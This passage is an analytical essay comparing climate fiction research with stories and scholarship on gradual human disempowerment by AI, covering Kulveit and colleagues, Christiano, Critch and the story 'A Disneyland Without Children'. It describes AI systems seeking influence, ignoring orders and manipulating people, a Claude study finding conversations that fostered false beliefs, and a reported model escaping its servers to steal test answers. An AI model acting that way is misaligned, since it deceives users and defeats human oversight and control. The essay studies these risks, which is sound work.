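Sabherwal and Shreedhar (2022), in *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions*, tested a much less dramatic story about a day in the life of George, who binge-watches *Black Mirror*, has a vegan lunch with friends and signs a climate petition at work. They randomly assigned 903 British adults to four groups. Three groups read versions that differed in George's motive, which was to protect the environment, win other people's approval or look after his health. The fourth group read about a day with no climate actions.

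Afterwards, the participants rated their support, from 1 to 7, for ten policies that Britain needs to meet its climate targets but that often divide the public, such as a tax on meat and a ban on short domestic flights. Readers of the environmental version gave an average of 4.53, compared with 4.22 in the control group, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.46). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader of that version was more supportive than about 61% of the control group. Readers of the environmental version were also more willing to join in political action (0.24 standard deviations) and to do things like organising a meatless family picnic (0.20). The other two versions had no clear effect on any of these outcomes.

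Sabherwal and Shreedhar think the environmental George worked partly because readers identified with him. Readers' identification with him averaged 4.45 on another seven-point scale, compared with 3.76 for the George who wanted approval. But it averaged 4.33 for the George who was worried about his health, and his story did little to raise support for climate policy. Readers evidently also need to know that a character is acting for the sake of the climate.

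This is awkward for a writer depicting a catastrophe without an agent, in which people alter the climate while trying to do something else. The George who gives up meat for his health affects the climate unintentionally, as the bookkeeper does by driving to work, but his effect is good. The experiment didn't test how readers respond to a character who does harm by accident.

### Stories compared with facts

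The environmental version of George's story was less effective in a second study. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (Shreedhar, Sabherwal and Maldonado, 2024) reports this experiment, which was run in March 2022 with a new sample of 1,085 British adults. Each participant read the story, listened to it, watched it as a cartoon of five and a half minutes, read an unrelated story about George, or read a text of similar length based on a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

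People who read the facts rated the policies 4.78 out of 7, while those who read the story of George's day rated them 4.45, the same as the control group. The facts also made people more willing to act in their own lives. They made people much sadder too (4.22 out of 7, compared with 2.26 for the story), so sadness didn't stop them from supporting the policies.

Shreedhar and colleagues point out that the factual text and the story also described different kinds of solutions. The factual text discussed changes to whole energy systems, while the story described George changing his lunch, and readers may have become keener on whichever kind of solution they had just read about. The account of George's day could also be criticised as a weak story, since its readers were no more absorbed in it than other participants were in the climate report.

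Unlike the text, the cartoon increased pledges to an environmental charity. Each participant had earned £1 and could pledge part of it. Those who had watched the cartoon pledged an average of 47p, compared with 39p in the control group, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. They also felt happier and more hopeful than the people who had read or heard the same story.

This is one of the few signs that a climate story can change what people do, but it is weak. Overall, donations did not differ clearly between the three versions of the story and the control group, and the gap between the cartoon and the written version could have been chance. The stakes were also low, because the researchers picked five people at random and multiplied their choices by twenty, so a pledge of 47p cost a participant about 4p on average.

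Shreedhar and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of stories with facts that also had conflicting results. In one American experiment with 158 people, a story about a woman who cuts down on waste led to more recycling and larger donations than plain information did. In another, with 438 people, stories about the melting Arctic, one of them about the danger to Santa Claus and his reindeer, did no better than scientific information and seem to have made people less willing to act.

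Ordinary journalism can produce effects of a similar size. For *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025), Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues recruited 1,000 American climate sceptics and had two-thirds of them read a single news article about climate change. Their belief in climate change rose by more than 0.2 standard deviations compared with people who read about other subjects, but overall the articles had no effect on their support for climate policies, their intended behaviour or their donations. Climate fiction is therefore not unusual in changing beliefs more easily than behaviour.

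### Letters from 2050

If George was too dull, a more emotional story might have worked better. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested one on American parents. They described two versions of 2050, one in which the public had backed strong climate policies and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read about both in a factual report. Others read letters from an imaginary stranger in 2050, which the AI model GPT-4 wrote. A third group gave the model their child's name, age, gender and location, and received letters that seemed to come from that child as an adult.

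The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points when the letters came from a stranger and 0.54 when they came from the child. But support for a package of climate policies hardly differed between the groups. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.01 points lower with the stranger's letters and 0.05 lower with the child's, both well within the range of chance. Parents who had read letters were three or four percentage points more likely to donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but this could also have been chance.

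The letters may even have discouraged people. Parents who read the letters rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letters and 0.30 points for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that presenting two vivid futures side by side may have made the better one seem harder to reach.

Of the 2,422 parents who passed the initial checks, the experiment's main analysis included only the 1,654 who had opened both scenarios: 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the three groups were equally large to begin with, about 82% of the parents given the report opened both parts, but only 59% of those given letters from their child did. The parents who finished the letters may have been more patient or more interested than the rest, so the groups were no longer fully comparable.

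The experiment with letters found that a personal story about the future worked no better than a dry report on the same future. It didn't test whether imagining the future motivates people, because the parents in the control group also read about 2050. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) compared 17 ways of motivating 7,624 people and found that those aimed at thinking about the future did most to encourage both individual and collective action.

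### Hope, fear and dread

Schneider-Mayerson worried that the distress his readers described would discourage them, and that bleak novels might do more harm than good. Many writers and campaigners now recommend fiction that mixes fear and hope, sometimes called "ambitopian" fiction. In *The role of hope and fear in the impact of climate fiction* (2024), Malecki, Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues expected this mixture to make people more willing to act than either fear or hope alone. Mongabay India's *How hope and fear in climate fiction impact climate action intentions* (2025) reports that they tested this with 2,268 people in India and the United States, using Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*.

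Contrary to expectation, frightening fiction had more effect on the Americans than fiction that mixed fear with hope. In India, the mixture seemed to help a little, but only indirectly, through the hope and fear it aroused. Jagadish Thaker, one of the researchers, told Mongabay India that fear is "good for attention, not for action", although his own American results suggest otherwise.

The kind of fear may matter. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* reports that people who felt more fearful were more supportive of climate policies, while those who felt more dread were less supportive. Participants were not assigned to feel either emotion, so some other difference between them might explain the result. Still, the distinction could help explain why some readers in the 2016 survey wanted to act and others gave up. A novelist would probably struggle to frighten readers without also making some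 of them feel dread.

Children may react differently from adults. In *Hope or fear?*, Koolen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2026) had 142 children listen to either hopeful or fearful passages from Hannah Gold's novel *The Last Bear*. In both groups, the children's attitudes didn't change and they became slightly less willing to act. But there was no comparison group that heard neither set of passages, so the drop might have come from boredom with the questions rather than from the book.

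### One story or hundreds

These studies don't measure the effect of a whole novel. George's day takes a few minutes to read, and even "The Tamarisk Hunter" is a short story. Someone who spends two weeks reading about Lauren Olamina in *Parable of the Sower* may be affected more. Schneider-Mayerson thinks his experiment probably shows the least that climate fiction can do, because people outside the experiment read longer works and also encounter the subject in films, songs and the news. He argues that repeated messages can make an effect last.

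Repetition could make a short-lived effect last. Suppose a story raises a reader's worry by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of what remains of that increase fades each week. After four weeks, only about 0.01 is left, which is too little for an ordinary experiment to detect. But if she reads a new story every week, her worry builds up until it is 0.4 above its starting level just after each story and 0.2 above it just before the next, and it stays in that range for as long as she keeps reading them.

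This only works if the fiftieth story affects a reader as much as the first. The reader might instead get used to the stories, as Twitter users got used to unusual weather, or start avoiding them, like the critic who put off reading eco-disaster novels. The experiments couldn't test this because no participant read enough climate fiction.

Experiments may also exaggerate the effects of climate fiction. Researchers pay people to read a text that many would never have chosen, check that they read it attentively, and then usually question them within minutes. Some participants may guess what result the researchers want. Most experiments also measure what people say they believe or might do, and people can easily say they would join a protest without ever joining one.

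Evidence from outside the laboratory is rare. Shreedhar and colleagues mention a study that found *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, led to a short-lived rise in purchases of carbon offsets. This is evidence of actual spending, but the film isn't fiction. NCN, Poland's national science funding agency, has backed a plan for 14 more studies of climate fiction, 12 of them experiments, meant to examine behaviour as well as beliefs.

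### Slow and sudden plots

None of these experiments compared a gradual disaster with a sudden one. The episode of *Madam Secretary* has a typhoon, a deadline and a heroine with the power to send help, so we can't infer much from its success about whether a story without them would work. "The Tamarisk Hunter" takes place when the drought is already severe, and nothing goes wrong in George's day. In the frozen-lake experiments, people took a gradual change more seriously when it looked abrupt, but they were shown charts instead of stories.

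The best evidence on slow plots comes from a few readers in the 2016 survey. A man in Pennsylvania told Schneider-Mayerson that *The Windup Girl*, Bacigalupi's novel about a future Bangkok, had shown him that a terrifying future could be "a slow loss of survival tools" rather than an apocalypse. A court clerk in Tennessee who called himself very conservative didn't find Maggie Gee's *The Ice People* very exciting, but it made him think about small changes adding up. He had heard that the oceans were warming by a degree each year, and worked out that they would be ten degrees warmer in ten years.

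His reasoning is just what Nixon would want from a reader, but his figure is more than thirty times the global rate of warming. A novel can apparently persuade a reader that slow changes accumulate without conveying how slow they are.

In a chapter of Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues' book, Nicolai Skiveren examines whether audiences feel slow violence when they watch *Plastic China*, a documentary about waste. A direct test would need two versions of the same story. In one, a storm surge might ruin a family's farm overnight, while in the other, salt seeps into the fields for thirty years until nothing will grow. Both versions would need the same family, length and final loss.

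Researchers would also need to measure whether fiction helps people notice gradual harm, since Nixon's complaint was that they fail to notice it in the first place. Researchers so far have mostly asked whether people worry more, support a policy or give money. None of these experiments tested whether readers were quicker to spot the next slow change after finishing the story.

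## What is gradual disempowerment by AI, and how has it been told so far?

People might not notice a slow loss of their own influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could cause this loss for humanity as a whole without any system plotting to take over. Most earlier warnings were about a machine that deceives its makers and then seizes control. In this version, companies, governments and ordinary people hand over one job after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply.

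### Why institutions serve people

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to be paid. She can afford it because somebody pays her to work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of American GDP, and report that labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy therefore produces roughly what people want, but only as long as they have money to spend. Most of them get that money by doing work that others need.

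Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave many of them a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, as a sign of what happens when that need weakens. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can more easily ignore them.

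Culture has had a looser safeguard. Beliefs and customs could spread only through people, so a creed that destroyed its followers eventually had no one left to spread it.

People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' need for people matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left the rest to humans. AI could take over the rest, and a company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't.

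The early stages might be pleasant. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. People might also keep getting richer while losing influence. Suppose they start with 90% of a country's income, and AI-run companies that trade mostly with one another have the other 10%. If people's income grows by 2% a year and the companies' by 20%, after twenty years people are about 49% richer but have only 26% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford food.

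### How one loss leads to another

Voters could use the government to protect them from the economy, but they could lose influence over the government too. If it taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for money instead of funding it through their taxes, so they would have less to bargain with. A state that protected people from manipulative AI-made films and news would gain power over what voters hear. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

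This is the most original part of the argument, because it explains why separate remedies might fail, though it is also quite speculative. A payment guaranteed to every citizen would give a government less leverage than one that officials could cut off. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that the outcome is certain, but they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen inside a public body. Once AI systems allocate the body's resources, human deliberation looks slow and expensive by comparison, and managers remove it as they would any other bottleneck. In the town council whose AI system drafts the budget, someone might propose dropping the second public hearing because the first never changes anything.

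### A collapse at the end, or none

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system wiping out humanity. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this build-up of harms to that of greenhouse gases.

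Her example is set in 2040. Forged videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals steal people's identities by hacking their internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others worse. For instance, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

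Kasirzadeh's version is easier to dramatise than Kulveit and colleagues' because it ends in a collapse, so a novelist could end the story with a blackout. In Kulveit and colleagues' version, the power stations could keep running and elections could take place on time, and a novelist would have to decide where to stop.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Researchers have only begun to look for evidence and don't yet agree on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone.

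*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for measuring the disempowerment of one person with an AI adviser. It subtracts what she can expect to achieve with the adviser from what she could have achieved alone at the start, judging both by her original goals. Suppose the council could once write a budget worth 70 points by its own standards. Ten years later, the AI system's drafts are worth 80, but the councillors could manage only 40 without it. The formula gives minus 10, so the council has gained. But the budget it could write alone is now worth 30 points less, and the paper tracks this fallback separately. The possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants is left for later work.

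The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

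Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. In the worst cases, the model told users that spies were following them, or scripted a courtship message by message, including how many hours to wait before replying.

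Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Users had adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them, in 0.048% of conversations, and had sent a message or taken another step that they regretted in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may not tell the chatbot. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. But the people who submit ratings may have changed during that year, so the rise doesn't show that the models got worse.

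The ratings deserve some caution. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

A bigger limitation is that the study hardly covers the institutions Kulveit and colleagues worry about, so it can't show whether voters or workers are losing power. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. In their view, someone who uses satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars hasn't lost anything important. By this standard, a council that forgot how to write a budget wouldn't be disempowered as long as it was still happy with the budgets.

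The evidence about jobs, which bears more directly on the economic part of the argument, is mixed. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Even a clear loss of jobs would confirm only the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which also requires that loss to weaken people's influence over governments and culture.

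### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these accounts leave out society's reaction. He accepts that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe feedback, but says that in their accounts it always makes matters worse, as if nobody would push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička expects groups that depend on the AI industry to clash with groups that have lost work or freedom to it. The European Union, China and the United States may also take different paths.

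Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about such conflict, but it does explain why resistance might fail. A government with AI surveillance and automated police could break up a protest before it grew, and countries that slowed down could fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička's own examples are not very encouraging either, since he notes the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment anyway, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt.

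Another doubt is whether the loss would be permanent. If AI systems did what people told them, people could in principle take their old jobs back. Some researchers therefore think the slow catastrophe becomes irreversible only if the machines resist, which would make it a version of the older story about AI systems that seek power. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how people could get stuck. By the time they wanted to undo the changes, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it, and by "everyone" he mostly meant machines.

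### Going out with a whimper

Christiano had already written one of the first accounts of such a future in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A machine can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because his vote is easy to measure, but it can't learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would make his society better.

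In Christiano's account, as machines improve, goals that are easy to measure displace those that are not. Police forces reduce the number of complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding it. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. People notice that something is wrong and demand reform, but their efforts are badly aimed. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

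The first half is a vivid outline but hardly a story, because nobody in it wants anything in particular or runs into trouble. The second half, "going out with a bang", describes systems that seek influence and ends with machines failing one after another. It has the best scene, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

Some readers took the first half to be peaceful, but a commenter on the post objected that it seems so only because Christiano doesn't mention armies. If every effective army is robotic by then, the machines' power rests on force, whether or not they use it. A writer who leaves out the armies could make the future look gentler than it is.

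Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, gave the idea something like a plot in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies buy software that advises managers, then let it replace the managers. The automated companies do more and more business with one another, and people can no longer tell what many of them are for. By the time everyone agrees that this "production web" is dangerous, people depend on it too heavily to shut it down. It gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen people need. Because the main characters are companies, readers can follow the events but have no person to worry about.

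### *A Disneyland Without Children*

L Rudolf L, who writes about AI on the website LessWrong, put people into a similar future in *A Disneyland Without Children* (2023). He took the title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined a society full of technological marvels with no conscious beings left to enjoy them.

Two astronauts, Alice and Charlie, arrive at a distant planet after a third, Bob, died during the journey. They hope to find help against something they call the Blight, which is spreading towards their home from another star. Grey factories cover the land, and driverless lorries run between them in perfect order, but nobody answers the radio. A rover slips into one factory and films an assembly line making purple toy animals with black eyes. Other factories make clothes and cars that go straight from warehouses to recycling.

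In a cave by the sea, another rover finds a skeleton and a cabinet containing a disk. The last file on the disk is a video of the planet's history, which closely resembles Earth's, down to a speech with the words "I have a dream". The video then shows nearly thirty headlines. Office work becomes automated, and a chief executive resigns because his board wants him to defer to an AI system in every decision. The economy grows by 21% a year. A government orders its largely automated police force to raid a company, but the force doesn't carry out the raid. A prime minister reassures the public that the statistics have never looked so good. Later headlines report that people are starving because agricultural companies have found more profitable uses for their land. In one country, a revolution overthrows the government, but the trains keep running and drive through the crowds on the tracks.

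Finally, a starving alien tells the camera from the cave, "On paper, I am rich beyond all imagination", but it has no say in the new world and can't find food. Alice and Charlie realise that nothing here will help them and leave, while the toys keep coming off the assembly line.

The headlines contain nearly all of the gradual disempowerment but little of the story's emotion. Most of the emotion comes from the toys, which seem to look at Alice as they pass, and from the moment when she finds Charlie's room empty and thinks she is alone above a dead planet. Much like William Gibson in *The Peripheral*, Rudolf has someone who lives after the catastrophe explain it. Readers have a reason to sit through the explanation because by then they badly want to know who the toys are for.

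The astronauts' software can't translate names, so every company and country in the headlines appears as "[no translation]". This detail suits the subject well because readers see each decision but never learn whom to blame.

Part of Jedlička's complaint does not apply to the headlines, which appeared three years before he made it. In them, the aliens protest, campaign to ban profit-maximising AI systems and start a revolution, but they lose, mostly because the factories and trains now run without them.

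A reader on LessWrong asked who was buying all these products, and why shareholders didn't sell their shares when they saw where things were heading. Rudolf replied that the customers were other AI systems. One might run a furniture shop, and another might keep stocking offices with chairs long after the staff had gone. If some shareholders sold, hedge funds would buy. He admitted that it wasn't obvious who would buy the toys, and that he had chosen these examples for storytelling rather than economics. He also thought this exact future unlikely. But the toys are more memorable than a plausible cargo, such as computer parts.

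### Why there are so few

In a later review of his own story, Rudolf was struck that LessWrong's readers, who love fiction and worry about AI, had written so few concrete stories of realistic AI catastrophe. The exceptions he named were about sudden takeovers. He blamed the subject matter, joking that a plain account of it would put him to sleep: "many actors continued to be compelled by local incentives towards collective loss of control".

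His parody has the faults of many real accounts. The "actors" have no names or faces, and nobody makes a choice that could have gone the other way. Rudolf's solution was an image of a wonderland that grows more splendid as it becomes more deformed. He thought the result was decent but too long, and another reader found Alice and Charlie's personalities distracting. The image works best once the people are dead, though, and doesn't help much in depicting the decades when they are still alive and working.

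Writers have more often covered those decades in future histories, which report imagined events year by year as if they had already happened. The best known, *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is mainly about a race between the United States and China and a fast loss of control. Rudolf has written a slower one that runs to 2040. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's page *L Rudolf L*, the blogger Scott Alexander was most interested in its prediction about work. Governments in Rudolf's scenario require companies to keep employing humans for decisions that AI systems could make without them, and there is no mass unemployment or guaranteed income.

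A novelist could write about someone in such a job who approves four hundred decisions a day, knows that her approval changes nothing, and still worries about her performance review. Unlike a headline, a novel could also show her colleagues, her salary and her reason to keep quiet.

It is hard to name a novel or film from 2025 or 2026 whose main plot is gradual disempowerment. Christiano's and Critch's posts, Kasirzadeh's scenario, Rudolf's two attempts and Alexander's 2016 post *Ascended Economy?* make six tellings, and only *A Disneyland Without Children* is a short story in the usual sense. There may well be others, since the subject has no label, prize or test like those that make climate fiction easy to count. Older fiction sometimes came close. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, cared for by a vast machine that no one alive understands as a whole.

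## Is gradual disempowerment harder to narrate than climate change?

The shortage of stories about gradual disempowerment doesn't prove that the subject is unusually hard to narrate, because climate novelists have had a long head start. Ballard published a novel about a flooded London in 1962, while Kulveit and colleagues only named gradual disempowerment in January 2025. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, written about a year later by one of the same researchers, reports that the idea tends to resonate more than rogue AI with people outside AI safety. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, cites a survey in which 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021. So there may already be an audience for novels about gradual disempowerment.

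### Comparing the two risks

The political scientist Peter Katzenstein treats the two risks as a pair in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*. In both cases people are changing something they live inside, and it changes them in turn. He calls this "intravention", because an intervention would come from outside. He also argues that nobody can now locate the engine of change or its consequences in one part of the world, which would make both subjects equally hard to set in a particular place. But AI seems easier to place, judging by his own figures. Of the $80 billion that the world spent on AI in 2021, half was spent in the United States and a quarter in China.

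Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), object to comparing AI to nuclear war. They prefer the comparison with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight and harvests fail in countries that no bomb has hit. According to *Today's AI Threat*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CISAC, they expect AI to disrupt global systems through similarly "uncertain and complex cascades". Nuclear winter is closer to gradual disempowerment than a comet is, but it still begins with a war that somebody orders, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone ordering it.

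Wakefield (2026), in *Frontier Panic*, argues that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet, and that the plot is the same: an expert announces a dangerous threshold and asks everyone to stay behind it. Her example from climate science is Johan Rockström, who in 2010 compared humanity to a man standing at the edge of Victoria Falls. Wakefield, a geographer who thinks both alarms stifle experimentation, replies that people travel from around the world to stand there. She also notes that climate writers cast modern humans as the threat, while warnings about AI cast them as endangered by the machine.

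That reversal should make AI the easier subject, since readers would rather be the victim than the culprit. The threshold is less useful, because it suits a sudden takeover. In gradual disempowerment, nobody has found the points beyond which people can't recover their influence, so a novelist can't place a warning before them. Kulveit and colleagues list finding these points among the open research questions.

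### No thermometer

In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) points out that scientists can track climate change with thermometers, satellites and ice cores but have nothing comparable for AI. Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI firms, wants the United Nations to sponsor a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel, that would report perhaps every six months. In *Calling the Odds on Doomsday*, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt asks whether AI has an equivalent to the climate's average temperature and answers "Sort of".

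Human influence is harder to measure than temperature, on which two thermometers in the same town would agree to within a degree or so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of big corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws have become. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, because the score depends on which kinds of influence one counts. Suppose a town holds fair elections, which score 1, but its council passes every budget that an AI system drafts, which scores 0. The town's overall score is 0.8 if elections get 80% of the weight and 0.2 if they get 20%.

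A novelist rarely needs to cite data, but it helps if the data exist. When a grandmother in a climate novel says that winters used to be colder, readers know that the records support her. In a novel about gradual disempowerment, a retired official might say that people used to make the decisions, and a younger colleague might answer that they only ever followed the manual. Readers may not know whom to believe, which could make the 
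argument between the characters more interesting but weaken the novel as a warning.

The story of gradual disempowerment also lacks a natural beginning, as Bergthaller found with climate change. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* says the process may already be under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it "a bit unclear how far back to go".

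### Help and harm

Fossil fuels also seemed helpful, but much of the harm came decades later and to other people. With gradual disempowerment, the help and the harm can be the same thing. For example, councillors could forget how to write a budget because AI gives them good drafts. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government run largely by AI to look efficient and even benevolent at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services.

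*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* compares AI to a button that pays $1,000,000 each time someone presses it and warms the Earth by a fraction of a degree. The comparison fits the bookkeeper better than the council, because most of the warming from her button reaches strangers, while the council and its own voters bear much of the loss from theirs.

A council that has lost its influence has no injury like Animal's bent spine for a writer to describe. If people eventually starve, as they do in *A Disneyland Without Children*, the gradual part is over by then. Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal in modern states. The comparison leaves out that these peoples lost their influence as settlers took their land and killed many of them,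 which would give a novelist plenty of injuries to describe.

Writers have dramatized the loss of power without physical injury before. King Lear gives away his kingdom but keeps his title and a hundred knights. Two of his daughters then argue the hundred down to fifty, twenty-five and finally none, asking at each step why he needs so many. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared", which is a fair description of the play's first two acts. Shakespeare had the advantage of daughters who wanted Lear out of the way and a storm that soon followed. But audiences feel the loss before the storm, mostly because Lear feels it.

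A character who feels no loss is harder to write about. In Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude, users tended to like the exchanges that carried the most risk, though some changed their minds later. People who had sent messages the model wrote for them said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A novelist could build a chapter on that moment. Sharma and colleagues also imagine someone who loves a forest but, short of time, asks an AI system to write her objection to a building project. If it misstates her view, she has acted against her own values without being deceived about the forest or changing her mind. She might discover this when a neighbour congratulates her on the letter. An institution's loss is harder to recognise because it can't be found in any single letter.

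People in the same town could also disagree about whether they have lost anything. Jedlička points out that people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not it is. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt a society before the AI arrives. A crowd might storm a public office whose computer had treated everyone fairly. This gives a novelist conflict even though the computer has harmed no one, but readers could reasonably conclude that the crowd was the danger.

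### A machine that talks

Writers depicting gradual disempowerment have to keep readers from thinking that the AI systems have a plan, a problem they wouldn't have with carbon dioxide. AI systems hold conversations, and Katzenstein observes that people have begun to say "an AI" instead of "AI", which turns a method of computation into a sort of person. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google fired him after he said so publicly.

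Ian McEwan has written a novel about each risk. In *Solar*, he needed a human character, a gluttonous physicist, to dramatize climate change. In *Machines Like Me* (2019), which Katzenstein mentions at the end of his chapter, the machine itself can be a character because it is a handsome robot called Adam. Much of the plot concerns Adam's love for his owner's girlfriend and the evidence he gives to the police about her, while mass unemployment and unrest stay mostly in the background. A humanlike machine is so interesting that it can easily distract readers from the people losing their jobs.

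Readers who grew up with Skynet will also expect a helpful machine to turn on people, and may feel cheated if it never does. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people can lose power without the machine wanting anything. But scheming machines are no longer purely fictional. Wakefield describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's servers in July 2026 and attacked another company's platform to steal the answers to a test. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* also treats scheming and gradual disempowerment as compatible, since competition could make people both hand over power and ignore warning signs. A novelist can realistically include a rogue machine, but it will probably make readers forget that people also handed over power.

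A writer could also make the machine honest. An official might ask it whether she should check its work, be told that she should, and go home early without checking.

### Time, place and companies

Time is much less of a problem for a novelist writing about gradual disempowerment than for one writing about climate change. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that "gradual" means gradual compared with a sudden takeover, not slow in years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which democracy becomes an empty form over about thirty years. A woman who starts work at 25 could see all of that before she retires, so the story needs only one character, where Proulx needed dozens to follow the forest to its end. Katzenstein writes that people feel hope and anxiety about human time but hardly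 any emotion about geological time, and a novelist writing about AI has no reason to leave human time.

The speed is also a problem for novelists, because a novel set in the near future may be out of date before it is published. Chatonsky thought for decades that machines more intelligent than people were something his grandchildren would face, then decided about a year before writing his essay that he had been badly wrong.

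The settings are ordinary too. People lose influence in offices, council chambers and kitchens, where realist novels already take place, so the plot doesn't need an improbable event such as a tornado. This largely removes Ghosh's problem with improbable events, but it doesn't solve Nixon's problem that slow harm is dull.

AI companies are obvious candidates for the villain. Jedlička says a small group of corporations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, controls leading AI research. According to *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, many AI companies more or less openly aim to automate all human labour. Chatonsky expects AI companies to lobby against anything that slows them down, as oil companies did.

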